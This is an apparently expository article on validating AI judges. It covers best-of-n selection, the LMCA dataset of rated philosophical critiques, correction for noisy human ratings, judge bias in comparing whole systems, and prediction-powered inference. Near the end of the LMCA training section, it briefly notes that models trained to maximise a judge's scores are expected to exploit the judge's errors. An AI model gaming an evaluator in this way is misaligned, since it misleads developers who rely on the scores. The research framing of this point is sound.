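All ten judges beat random choice, but four did worse than the greedy answer. By Brogden's rule, a judge in this setting would need a within-prompt correlation of about 0.16 to match the greedy answer. A judge with a correlation of 0.3 would help, but by about half as much as its recovery suggests. For a developer who would otherwise use the greedy answer, the estimated gain is the gain formula's figure minus the greedy answer's advantage over a random one.

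These averages combine very different results across tasks. Most judges improved results for following instructions and slightly improved them for maths, but they usually made programming results worse. On two sets of maths problems, no judge reliably beat the simple method of taking the most common final answer among the ten.

Zhou and colleagues also found that direct comparisons usually worked better than separate scores from 1 to 5. When the judges scored answers separately, their scores were too high, and some regularly gave all ten answers the same high score. But comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 judgements, while scoring them separately takes ten.

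Their results also show that easy comparisons can hide differences between judges. On RewardBench, an older benchmark whose pairs come from different models, the accuracies of the 8B and 70B versions of Skywork-Critic differ by only 4%. When the answers came from one model, the larger judge improved on the greedy answer by more than four times as much as the smaller one did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge can often pick the better answer in a RewardBench pair from style or formatting, which helps less when the same model wrote both answers.

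## Rating philosophical arguments: when the human scores are noisy too

Developers can only validate an automated judge of philosophical arguments by comparing it with human ratings, because nobody can check a verdict on free will the way a computer checks whether a program runs or a maths answer is right. Human ratings also contain errors, which may explain part of any disagreement with the judge.

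In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) introduced LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a collection of critiques with expert ratings. They reason that experts who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true may still agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good. By August 2026, LMCA contained 560 texts that each defend a position, 1,461 critiques of them and 2,140 ratings. The topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and the risks of AI.

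### How the experts rate a critique

Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Centrality measures how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false, and strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes. The experts also score correctness, clarity, irrelevant content and whether the critique sticks to a single issue. For the overall score, they start from the product and adjust it up or down for other virtues and faults.

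One position is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports a belief, and three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave it 0.9. The second premise is partly a moral claim, since it implies that Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs are true, and a critique that made this point got 0.95, 1 and 1 from the experts.

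The researcher Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 critiques have only one rating. A judge that agrees with LMCA is therefore largely agreeing with Cooper.

When experts' scores for a critique differ widely, they discuss it and can add a revised score. To test this, four experts rated the same 52 critiques and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings. They were told to change a score only in response to an argument, not just because others disagreed. Many large disagreements were about what a text meant or how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion reduced most of them to 0.3 or less, but three remained large.

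Some of the noise came from carelessness. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her scores before the discussion, which reduced the average distance between her scores and the group's final scores from 0.123 to 0.077, on a measure that combines the rubric's scales.

### The published score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a model's LMCA score as the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the human ratings are noisy, even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about 0.85 (the correlation ceiling), or a score of about 85.

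LMCA makes up 60% of the index presented in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026). The other 40% is split equally between ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent, and DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory. On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. The estimated ceiling for the whole index is about 91.

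Even perfect scores on the other two tests would contribute only 40 points, so Opus 5's LMCA score must be at least about 56. The best LMCA scores were still well below 85, though Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling in about a year. METR, an independent evaluator, has since used LMCA in its preliminary tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

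### Correcting a correlation for noise

Suppose each human score H is the sum of a stable part T, the average that many similar raters would give, and a random error. The judge's score S is likewise the sum of a stable part J and an error that changes from run to run. Reliability is the stable part's share of the variance:

$$R_H = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(H)}, \qquad R_J = \frac{\text{Var}(J)}{\text{Var}(S)}$$

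If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they have no effect on the covariance of S and H, which equals the covariance of J and T. But they do increase the SDs of S and H, which appear in the denominator of the correlation. The SD of J is √R<sub>J</sub> times the SD of S, and the SD of T is √R<sub>H</sub> times the SD of H. Substituting these gives

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(J,T)}{\text{SD}(S)\,\text{SD}(H)} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_J R_H}$$

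Psychologists call this shrinkage "attenuation." A perfect judge has r<sub>true</sub> = 1 and no noise of its own, so its observed correlation is √R<sub>H</sub>, the correlation ceiling. A ceiling of 0.85 implies a reliability R<sub>H</sub> of about 0.72.

Two independent sets of ratings correlate at R<sub>H</sub>, which is lower than the ceiling for a judge, so a perfect judge would agree with the raters better than they agree with each other. In *DR³-Eval*, for example, experts correlated with each other at 0.83. If that figure compares single experts, a perfect judge could correlate with one of them at 0.91.

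Someone who plans to use a judge as it is should correct only for the human noise, because the judge's noise will also affect its choices. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that language models' scores vary between runs, in the worst case almost arbitrarily. Correcting for the judge's noise as well would estimate how good the judge could be if someone averaged its scores over a great many runs.

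If a judge has an observed correlation of 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.85, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / 0.85, or about 0.71. This is approximate because the 0.85 estimate comes from only about 50 critiques. With a ceiling of 0.80, the corrected correlation would be 0.75, and with 0.90 it would be 0.67.

The correction is larger for a judge that correlates at 0.30 with a single rater whose reliability is 0.4. Dividing 0.30 by √0.4 gives about 0.47. If the developer had averaged four such raters, the average would have a reliability of 0.73 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and the same judge would have correlated with that average at 0.40. The correction doesn't remove sampling error, and it widens the confidence interval by the same factor as it raises the correlation. With one rater and 100 outputs, the corrected interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.74.

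### What the correction changes for selection

Suppose the judge with a correlation of 0.30 chooses among ten answers to one prompt, and the single rater's scores for such answers have an SD of 2 points. Under the normal model, the judge gains 0.30 × 1.54 × 2, or 0.92 points. A perfect judge would seem to gain 3.08 points, so the judge recovers 30% of the apparent gain.

But part of that 2-point SD is noise. The stable part has an SD of 2 × √0.4, or 1.26 points, so a perfect judge would gain only 1.95 points. The actual judge gains 0.47 × 1.54 × 1.26, which is still 0.92 points. The correction raises recovery from 30% to 47% because it lowers the possible gain, not because the actual judge gains more points.

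A developer deciding whether to use the judge can therefore estimate the gain in points using the raw correlation and raw SD. The correction matters more for deciding whether to look for a better judge, because it shows how much improvement is still possible.

### When some outputs are harder to rate

A single reliability figure hides differences between outputs. People may agree about a terrible answer and disagree about a mediocre one, and some outputs may have more ratings than others. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the ceiling in a way that allows for both. Let m<sub>i</sub> be the number of ratings for output i and s<sub>i</sub>² their variance. If the raters' errors are independent, the noise in the average rating has variance s<sub>i</sub>²/m<sub>i</sub>. Let V be the variance of the average ratings across all n outputs. Then

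$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{V - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2/m_i}{V}}$$

Suppose V is 1. Half the outputs have five ratings each, with a variance of 0.25, which gives a noise variance of 0.05. The other half have three ratings each, with a variance of 1.35, which gives 0.45. The average noise variance is 0.25, so the ceiling is √0.75, or 0.87.

Cumlin recommends at least 50 outputs with at least three ratings each. Most LMCA critiques have fewer than three, so an estimate of this kind would have to use the small set that four to six experts rated.

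He tested the formula by splitting the ratings in existing datasets into halves. The square of the ceiling should match the correlation between the halves. For speech clips with eight ratings each, both numbers were 0.80. For films with 5 to 583 ratings each, both were about 0.73. A standard reliability measure, which assumes every item has the same number of ratings, gave 0.90 for the films.

He then applied the method to a program that predicts how people rate the quality of recorded speech. The last column below divides the program's correlation by the ceiling.

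| Speech clips | Observed correlation | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Clean recordings | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| Bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

Noisy ratings explain part of the program's poor result on clips with bursts of distortion. But even after correcting for that noise, the program does much worse on these clips than on the full set, so it still needs improvement.

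### Errors that the judge and the raters share

The correction assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters'. Suppose both give longer answers higher scores, although length is uncorrelated with quality. The human scores correlate at 0.8 with quality and 0.4 with length, and the judge's scores correlate at 0.3 with quality and 0.6 with length. If the two sets of scores have nothing else in common, the correlation between them is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48.

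New raters with the same preference would reproduce the effects of both quality and length, so the reliability of the human scores is 0.8² + 0.4², or 0.80. Dividing 0.48 by √0.80 gives 0.54. The judge's real correlation with quality is 0.30, so the raw correlation of 0.48 was already too high, and the correction increased the error.

This is hard to rule out from the ratings alone. Cumlin reports that the errors in his two halves had a covariance below 10<sup>-18</sup> and treats this as evidence that they were independent. Real ratings would be unlikely to produce a number that small, so it is probably a result of his calculation method. In any case, splitting one group of raters in half can't reveal a bias that the whole group shares.

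LMCA has possible sources of shared error too. Emery Cooper checked her largest disagreements with the strongest AI judges, so some of her revised scores may have moved towards theirs. Her impression was that, on the 52 critiques, rechecking helped much more than seeing the models' ratings. Experts who have argued over a critique for an hour also no longer make independent errors, so their agreement after discussion would overstate how reliable one expert's first scores are.

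A corrected correlation above 1 indicates a problem, because a true correlation can't exceed 1. For example, an observed correlation of 0.70 with an assumed reliability of 0.4 gives 1.11. The reliability estimate may be too low, the judge and the raters may share errors, or the sample may be too small. Any of these problems can also be present when the corrected value is below 1.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

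Two experts can also give different scores without either making a mistake. One LMCA position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. One critique of it is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed about how far the position already took that objection into account. The average is 0.42, and the correction for attenuation treats each expert's distance from that average as error.

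LMCA's rubric is designed to limit such disagreements. For example, if a position is ambiguous, raters should mainly consider the plausible reading that makes the critique weakest. But Cooper and colleagues accept that some subjectivity remains.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Suppose people rate whether comments are toxic, and the form allows only one answer. Raters who think "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable must still pick one, and most of them might pick "not toxic". An automated judge that also rates both answers as reasonable but picks "toxic" will then seem to disagree with them, while a judge that misses the toxic reading altogether will seem to agree.

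Random noise in the human scores lowers every judge's expected correlation by the same factor, so with enough data the best judge still has the highest correlation. But differences in how people and judges choose between reasonable answers can reverse the judges' ranking.

An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes a simulation of this effect. For each item, the researchers generated the proportions of raters who would accept each possible set of answers. They made synthetic judges by adding different amounts of noise to these proportions, and they specified how raters and judges tend to choose one answer from a set. They then selected judges by various agreement measures and checked how often each selected judge matched the human population's decision on whether to allow an item.

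When people and judges had opposite habits, agreement with the majority label was only weakly related to how good a judge's decisions were. Random rating errors did less damage, even at a rate of 30%. When an answer such as "maybe" was added for ambiguous items, judges selected using one rating per item were as good as those selected using three without that option.

Guerdan and colleagues also compared five commercial models as judges on real comments. The data didn't record what share of the raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several values. When the share was 20% or less, picking the model that agreed most with the majority label gave the best judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5. At 30%, this method still picked Sonnet, but Sonnet's decisions matched people's on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small.

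The final version of the study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than judges Guerdan and colleagues selected by asking for all reasonable answers. The 31% figure is a maximum, so it shows that standard validation can choose a worse judge but gives little idea of how often it does.

### Ranking critiques of the same position

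LMCA's published correlation pools critiques of all 560 positions, so it has the same limitation for selection as the pooled correlation for the chatbot answers.

Cooper and colleagues therefore also use a weighted pairwise ranking error, which compares only critiques of the same position. If the expert's overall scores for two critiques are h<sub>i</sub> and h<sub>j</sub>, with h<sub>i</sub> the higher, and the judge's are s<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>j</sub>, the error is

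$$L_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_i > s_j \\ (h_i - h_j)/2 & \text{if } s_i = s_j \\ h_i - h_j & \text{if } s_i < s_j \end{cases}$$

They average this over all pairs of critiques of a position, then over positions.

Unlike squared error, the measure doesn't depend on how generous a judge is overall. In 2025, only a few of the best models had a lower squared error than someone who gave every critique the dataset's average score of just over 0.3. The weights also reduce the effect of noise in the expert's scores. If an expert gives two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, the difference may mean nothing, and a judge that reverses their order gets an error of only 0.02.

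Suppose a third critique of the same position has an expert score of 0.90. One judge puts only the two weaker critiques in the wrong order, and another does so only for the critiques at 0.90 and 0.45. Both judges order two of the three pairs correctly, but the first judge's average error is 0.007 and the second's is 0.15. Only the first would select the best critique.

The weighted error also measures how much a judge's mistakes matter in best-of-2 selection. Choosing the worse of two critiques loses h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>, and choosing at random loses half of that on average. Dividing the judge's error by the error of random choice therefore gives the share of the possible gain that the judge misses. In the 2025 tests, the error was 0.080 for GPT-5 and 0.173 for random ratings, so GPT-5 missed about 46% of the possible gain and recovered 54%, measured against Emery Cooper's scores.

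The main drawback is a shortage of suitable data. In 2025, many positions had only one critique or only bad ones. On the 52 critiques that several experts rated, GPT-5's error was 0.068 ± 0.07, a range too wide to be of much use.

### Training a judge on the experts' ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) describes an experiment that used LMCA to improve a judge. The researchers started with the model Qwen 3.6-27B and asked it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. The judge's score was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Training moved those probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating.

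The researchers split the data into training and test sets five different ways, and training reduced the ranking error on the test critiques every time. It closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge.

Most of the improvement came from bad critiques. On one test set, the researchers looked at critiques the expert rated 0.1 or below.

| Worthless critiques | Number | Original judge's average score | Original judge: 0.9 or above | Trained judge: 0.9 or above |
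|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Errors like the original judge's are especially harmful in best-of-n selection, where one bad critique with a very high score can beat every good one. With such a judge, generating more critiques also creates more chances for a serious error. If each worthless critique independently has a 29% chance of scoring 0.9 or above, the chance that at least one does so is 75% among four and 97% among ten.

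The fall from 29% to 0% doesn't by itself prove that the trained judge selects better, since lowering every score by half a point on the 0-to-1 scale would have produced the same fall without changing any choice. The ranking error is better evidence because such shifts don't affect it. On one of the five test sets, it fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and to 0.053 when the researchers trained the model for longer. By the best-of-2 calculation, the longer training roughly halved the gain that the judge misses.

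The 29% figure may also be too high for ordinary use, since some of the model-written critiques in LMCA were chosen because AI judges overrated them or disagreed about them. With only 58 critiques, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

A more serious concern is that model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak. A judge could reduce its ranking error just by learning to mark down anything that sounds like a language model, which wouldn't help it choose among outputs that all come from a language model. The researchers tested this by rewriting the critiques, and the trained judge kept its advantage. It also did better than the original judge on Mandarin translations in three of the five test sets, and longer training improved the Mandarin result on the one set where they tried it.

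These tests make it unlikely that the judge depends on particular wording, but the researchers acknowledge that it could still rely on superficial cues that survive a rewrite. Measuring the ranking error on model-written critiques alone would test more directly whether the judge can pick the best one. The researchers next plan to train models to produce critiques that the judge scores highly, and they expect those models to exploit its remaining errors.

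## Comparing whole systems by their average judge score

Developers often choose between whole systems rather than single outputs, for example when they decide which of two models to deploy or which instructions to give an AI agent. They run each system on many tasks, have a judge score the outputs, and compare the average scores. Averaging partly cancels the random errors in the scores of single outputs.

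### Output-level and system-level correlation

Suppose a developer collects N outputs from each of several systems. Let h<sub>ki</sub> be the reference score of output i from system k, and j<sub>ki</sub> the judge's score. A bar with the subscript k marks the average for system k. The output-level correlation describes agreement about outputs from the same system:

$$r_{\text{output}} = \frac{\sum_{k,i} (h_{ki} - \bar{h}_k)(j_{ki} - \bar{j}_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,i} (h_{ki} - \bar{h}_k)^2 \, \sum_{k,i} (j_{ki} - \bar{j}_k)^2}}$$

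The system-level correlation describes agreement about the averages:

$$r_{\text{system}} = \frac{\sum_k (\bar{h}_k - \bar{h})(\bar{j}_k - \bar{j})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (\bar{h}_k - \bar{h})^2 \, \sum_k (\bar{j}_k - \bar{j})^2}}$$

Here a bar without a subscript denotes an average over all systems. If the first formula didn't subtract each system's average, it would mix the two kinds of agreement.

Before researchers used language models as judges, they knew that a metric could agree with humans much better about whole systems than about individual answers. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) studied ROUGE-L, a metric based on the words an answer shares with a reference answer, in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. ROUGE-L agreed well with human ratings about which question-answering systems were better, but its correlation with human ratings of one system's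 answers was only 0.31. Most of the distinct answers in their data were correct but scored below 0.5, often because they used different words from the reference.

Language models show a similar gap. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of local knowledge, a Llama judge's system-level correlation with human ratings was above 0.95 in most conditions, while its correlation on single answers was around 0.6 to 0.8.

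### TensorZero's experiment

*Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents* (Mishler, 2026) reports an experiment by TensorZero, a company that makes software for AI developers. For each of five tasks, TensorZero tested 25 variants of an AI agent that differed in their instructions and underlying model. Each variant produced 50 traces (records of one attempt at a task). A program computed the true score of each trace, for example by checking whether the agent had solved a Wordle puzzle. Mishler compared these true scores with an automated evaluator's scores.

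| Task | Output-level r | Variant-level r | Better of two variants picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.81 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Wordle | 0.41 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Extracting names and similar items | 0.08 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Extracting data from confidentiality agreements | 0.28 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Business management | 0.22 | 0.50 | 64% |

The variant-level correlation was higher than the output-level correlation on every task, but by very different amounts. The output-level correlation predicted the variant-level one poorly. For example, the evaluator with the lowest output-level correlation, 0.08, ranked variants much better than the one with 0.28.

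TensorZero's products include evaluation tools, so the company benefits if developers believe that weak evaluators are worth running. The ground truth also isn't human ratings, so it's unclear how well the result carries over to qualities that only people can assess. A language model wrote the evaluators, and it had access to training examples and was told to match the ground truth as closely as possible. A judge working from a general rubric wouldn't have that advantage.

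### Why averaging helps

Measure quality and judge scores in SDs of one system's outputs, and suppose system A is better than system B by d. If the judge's scores rise by r for each SD of quality, its averages for the two systems should differ by r × d. Each average over N independent outputs has a variance of 1/N, so the difference between two averages has a variance of 2/N and a standard error of √(2/N). The chance that the judge ranks the systems correctly is therefore

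$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(r\,d\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

With r = 0.3 and a true gap of 0.3 SD, the better system has about a 74% chance of getting the higher average score at N = 100 outputs per system, and a 92% chance at N = 500. A perfect measure would reach 98% with 100 outputs. For a given gap, the chance depends on r² × N, so a judge at r = 0.3 needs about 11 times as many outputs (1/0.09) as a perfect measure for the same chance. If the true gap is 0.1 SD instead of 0.3, the developer needs nine times as many outputs, or 4,500 per system, for the same 92%.

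Giving both systems the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel. In Landesberg's chatbot data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts. At that share, 130 shared prompts would compare the systems about as precisely as 500 separate ones.

The same model predicts the system-level correlation. If the systems' true averages have an SD of g, the variance of the measured averages is g² + 1/N for the reference scores and r²g² + 1/N for the judge's. When both sets of scores come from the same outputs, the covariance is r(g² + 1/N), so

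$$r_{\text{system}} \approx r\sqrt{\frac{1 + N g^2}{1 + r^2 N g^2}}$$

With 50 outputs per system, a judge whose scores correlate at 0.3 with human ratings of individual outputs would reach a system-level correlation of 0.91 if the systems differ a lot (g = 1), but only 0.59 if they are similar (g = 0.3). A high system-level correlation can therefore result simply from including some very good and some very bad systems in the validation.

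The formula reproduces TensorZero's 0.96 for Wordle if g was about 1.1, and its 0.50 for business management if g was about 0.33. So the business evaluator wasn't necessarily biased, since the variants it scored may just have been hard to tell apart. The rise from 0.08 to 0.75 doesn't fit. It would require g to be about 2, which for a task scored only as success or failure means that nearly every variant almost always succeeds or almost always fails. That evaluator probably detected differences between variants that hardly showed up among traces from the same variant.

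The formula also shows a weakness in the 64% results. If all the variants were equally good (g = 0), the system-level correlation would still equal r, because the evaluator and the ground truth score the same traces and so partly agree about which variant happened by chance to do better on them. By the two-output formula from the simulation, an evaluator with r = 0.22 would then agree with the measured ranking on 57% of pairs, and one with r = 0.28 on 59%. Mishler describes 64% as meaningfully better than a coin toss, but much of that advantage could be agreement about luck, which wouldn't help a developer choose a variant to deploy. The evidence is much stronger for Wordle, where the evaluator reached 87% and this effect alone would produce only 63%.

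### Bias towards particular systems

The main objection to relying on averages is that averaging doesn't remove a judge's preference for one system's style, however many outputs the judge scores. With r = 0.3 and a true gap of 0.3 SD between two systems, the judge's averages should differ by only 0.09 SD. A bias of 0.1 SD towards the worse system would reverse their order.

| Outputs per system | Correct with no bias | Correct with 0.1 SD bias | Correct with 0.2 SD bias |
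|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 47% | 22% |
| 500 | 92% | 44% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 38% | under 0.1% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 16% | under 0.1% |

If a judge's bias is large enough to reverse the ranking of two systems, scoring more outputs makes the wrong ranking more likely. A given bias is more likely to do this when the judge is weak, because its scores respond less to real quality. At r = 0.8, the systems' average scores would differ by 0.24 SD, so with enough outputs the judge would still rank them correctly despite a bias of 0.2 SD.

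Mishler acknowledges this condition, noting that an evaluator can be biased as long as its bias doesn't favour the worse agent by enough to cancel that agent's real disadvantage. A bias that is the same for every system is harmless, but a developer can't confirm from the judge's scores alone that the bias is the same.

Measured biases are often large enough to matter. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested 48 judges on 63 systems, with 500 prompts each, and compared their rankings with one based on human votes. They defined a judge's bias towards system a as

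$$B_a = \text{average over opponents } b \text{ of } \left[W_{\text{judge}}(a,b) - W_{\text{human}}(a,b)\right]$$

where W(a,b) is how often a beats b. The best judge's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human ranking. Most judges strongly favoured a model called Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They placed one version of GPT-4 at a median rank of 38, while people ranked it 27th. The more a judge's bias varied between systems, the worse its ranking tended to be (r = -0.56).

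Gera and colleagues also found that some judges exaggerate real differences between systems, so that a system that beats another in 80% of human votes wins over 90% of the judge's comparisons. This makes the win rates wrong, but it lets a developer find the better system with fewer outputs. They corrected for this exaggeration before calculating the correlation between bias and ranking quality.

A more recent test used human votes on the same outputs the judges saw. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers from nine systems. They focused on 23 pairs of systems where human votes clearly favored one system. For each judge, they counted the system pairs for which no sample size they tried, up to 100 verdicts, reliably produced the same winner as the human votes.

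| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs never settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 of 23 |

Averaging works very well for the top two judges. Their agreement with single votes was low, but 25 verdicts reliably gave the human result on 22 pairs of systems, while human votes themselves needed a sample of 50 or more on eight pairs. Bias was a serious problem for the other judges. Luna, which comes from OpenAI, scored Anthropic's systems about 25 percentage points higher than voters did, so excluding judges from the same company as a system wouldn't have removed the worst bias in the study.

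Checking one judge against another helped only a little. Haiku and Flash-Lite each made one mistake, and it was the same one, so comparing them couldn't reveal it. Requiring either of them to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions but left an answer for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. They also note that votes reflect what users like, so a judge that disagrees with voters could still be right about which answer is more accurate.

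Researchers often validate a judge on single outputs and then use it to compare whole systems. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) used a GPT-4.1-mini judge to score 20 models at filling gaps in stories. The judge gave a model with 2 billion parameters the highest score, 4.02 out of 5, and one with 70 billion only 3.71. The researchers had checked the judge on 300 outputs, where its rank correlation with each of two people was around 0.6. That check supports using the judge on single outputs, but it can't rule out that the smaller model scored higher because the judge is biased toward its style.

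A biased judge can match or beat a small sample of human ratings, because small samples are noisy. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, compared metrics with human ratings of 261 translation systems. One metric, BERTScore, disagreed with the human result on 10.2% of pairs of systems. Bias accounted for 8.6 of those percentage points, so scoring more outputs would have helped very little. The metric was still as accurate as an evaluation with about 600 human ratings per system. Wei and Jia also calculated that detecting a gap of 1 point on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 ratings, even from an annotator who made no random errors, so a slightly biased judge may be the best measure a developer can afford for gaps that small.

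### When the judge is weaker than the models it ranks

Bias is a particular concern with new models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a weaker judge can completely reverse a ranking.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the answer key. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets five more right and B gets ten more, so their true scores are 85 and 90. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, the key counts correct answers as mistakes, so a model earns points only for wrong answers. A earns 15 points there and B earns 10, which gives A a total of 95 and B a total of 90.

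Real models don't differ so neatly, but their ranking can still be seriously distorted. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by grading the ten best models against answers from Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of the questions. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one, though not a full reversal of it.

A judge with high agreement can still rank models wrongly. If it agrees with the true verdict on 85% of each model's outputs, its errors could raise one model's score by 15 percentage points and lower another's by the same amount. A correct ranking would then be guaranteed only if the models were more than 30 points apart. Most judges will do much better than this worst case, but leading models often differ by only a few points, and agreement alone can't show that a judge is accurate enough to rank them.

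### Correcting the bias with human labels

A developer can estimate the bias by having people rate a random sample of the outputs. Suppose a judge gives one system an average of 7.0 over 10,000 outputs. People rate 200 of these outputs, and their scores average 0.6 points below the judge's scores for the same 200. Subtracting this difference from 7.0 gives a corrected estimate of 6.4. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the bias on average, whatever caused it. The developer has to repeat it for every system, because the bias may differ between systems.

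Human labels remain the main expense, so what matters is how many of them the judge can save. Without a judge, the average of n human ratings has a variance of 1/n, in units of the ratings' own variance. With a judge, the developer can predict each rating from the judge's score and use the human labels only to estimate what the prediction misses. The best straight-line prediction leaves a share 1 − r² of the variance. If the judge has scored a very large number of outputs, the corrected average therefore has a variance of (1 − r²)/n, and each human label is worth

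$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

labels without the judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that when both the judge and the human labels are simply right or wrong, no unbiased method that treats the scores as a black box can do better.

At r = 0.3, the factor is 1.10, so 91 human labels combined with the judge's scores give the same precision as 100 human labels alone. A judge with this correlation reduces the number of human labels needed by only about 9%, even though it achieves about 30% of the possible gain when used to select among outputs.

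| Correlation r | Share of possible selection gain | Human labels saved | Outputs needed to rank systems, relative to a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 70% | 49% | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 1.2 times |

Both readings of 0.3 are correct, because the selection gain is proportional to r, while the saving in labels depends on r², the measure by which hiring tests looked almost worthless. The same judge can also have a different correlation for each use, since selection depends on the correlation within each prompt, and estimating a system's average depends on agreement across all of that system's outputs.

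The r in the label formula should be the raw correlation with the ratings that the developer will actually collect. Correcting it for noise in the ratings would overstate the saving, because the noise is part of what the developer has to average away. Chaganty and colleagues give a version for a corrected correlation ρ:

$$\frac{1 + \gamma}{1 - \rho^2 + \gamma}$$

Here γ is the variance of the rating noise divided by the variance of the noise-free scores. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was about 1, so a corrected correlation of 0.3 would save only 4.5% of labels. In practice, using the metrics of 2018 saved 7% to 13%.

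*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests aiming for an r² of at least 0.4, or a correlation of about 0.63. At that level, simulations showed that each human label was as useful as about 1.5 labels without the judge. This threshold seems a sensible guide to whether a judge is worth using when someone needs unbiased averages, but falling below it would be a poor reason to reject a judge for best-of-n selection.

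### The limit of two

Dorner and colleagues found a stricter limit for the newest models. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, r² can't exceed 0.5, so using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the judge makes ten errors, as many as there are failures to find. If it catches all ten failures but also rejects ten correct answers, half of its rejections are wrong, r² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8. If it instead misses five failures and rejects five correct answers, r² falls to 0.20 and each label is worth only 1.25.

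In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the factor with yes-or-no verdicts stayed below two except when the best models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below two for models at least as good as the judge.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that can check a proof or run a program may be more accurate than the model that wrote it. Using the judge more selectively can also help. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the standard correction improved estimates only marginally when the judge's preferences correlated weakly with people's, but identifying comparisons on which the two were likely to agree made the estimates significantly more accurate.

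Larger savings require an assumption about the bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) concludes that comparisons alone can't separate a judge's bias from real quality. Researchers need some trusted labels or a specially designed test, such as presenting the same items in different ways.

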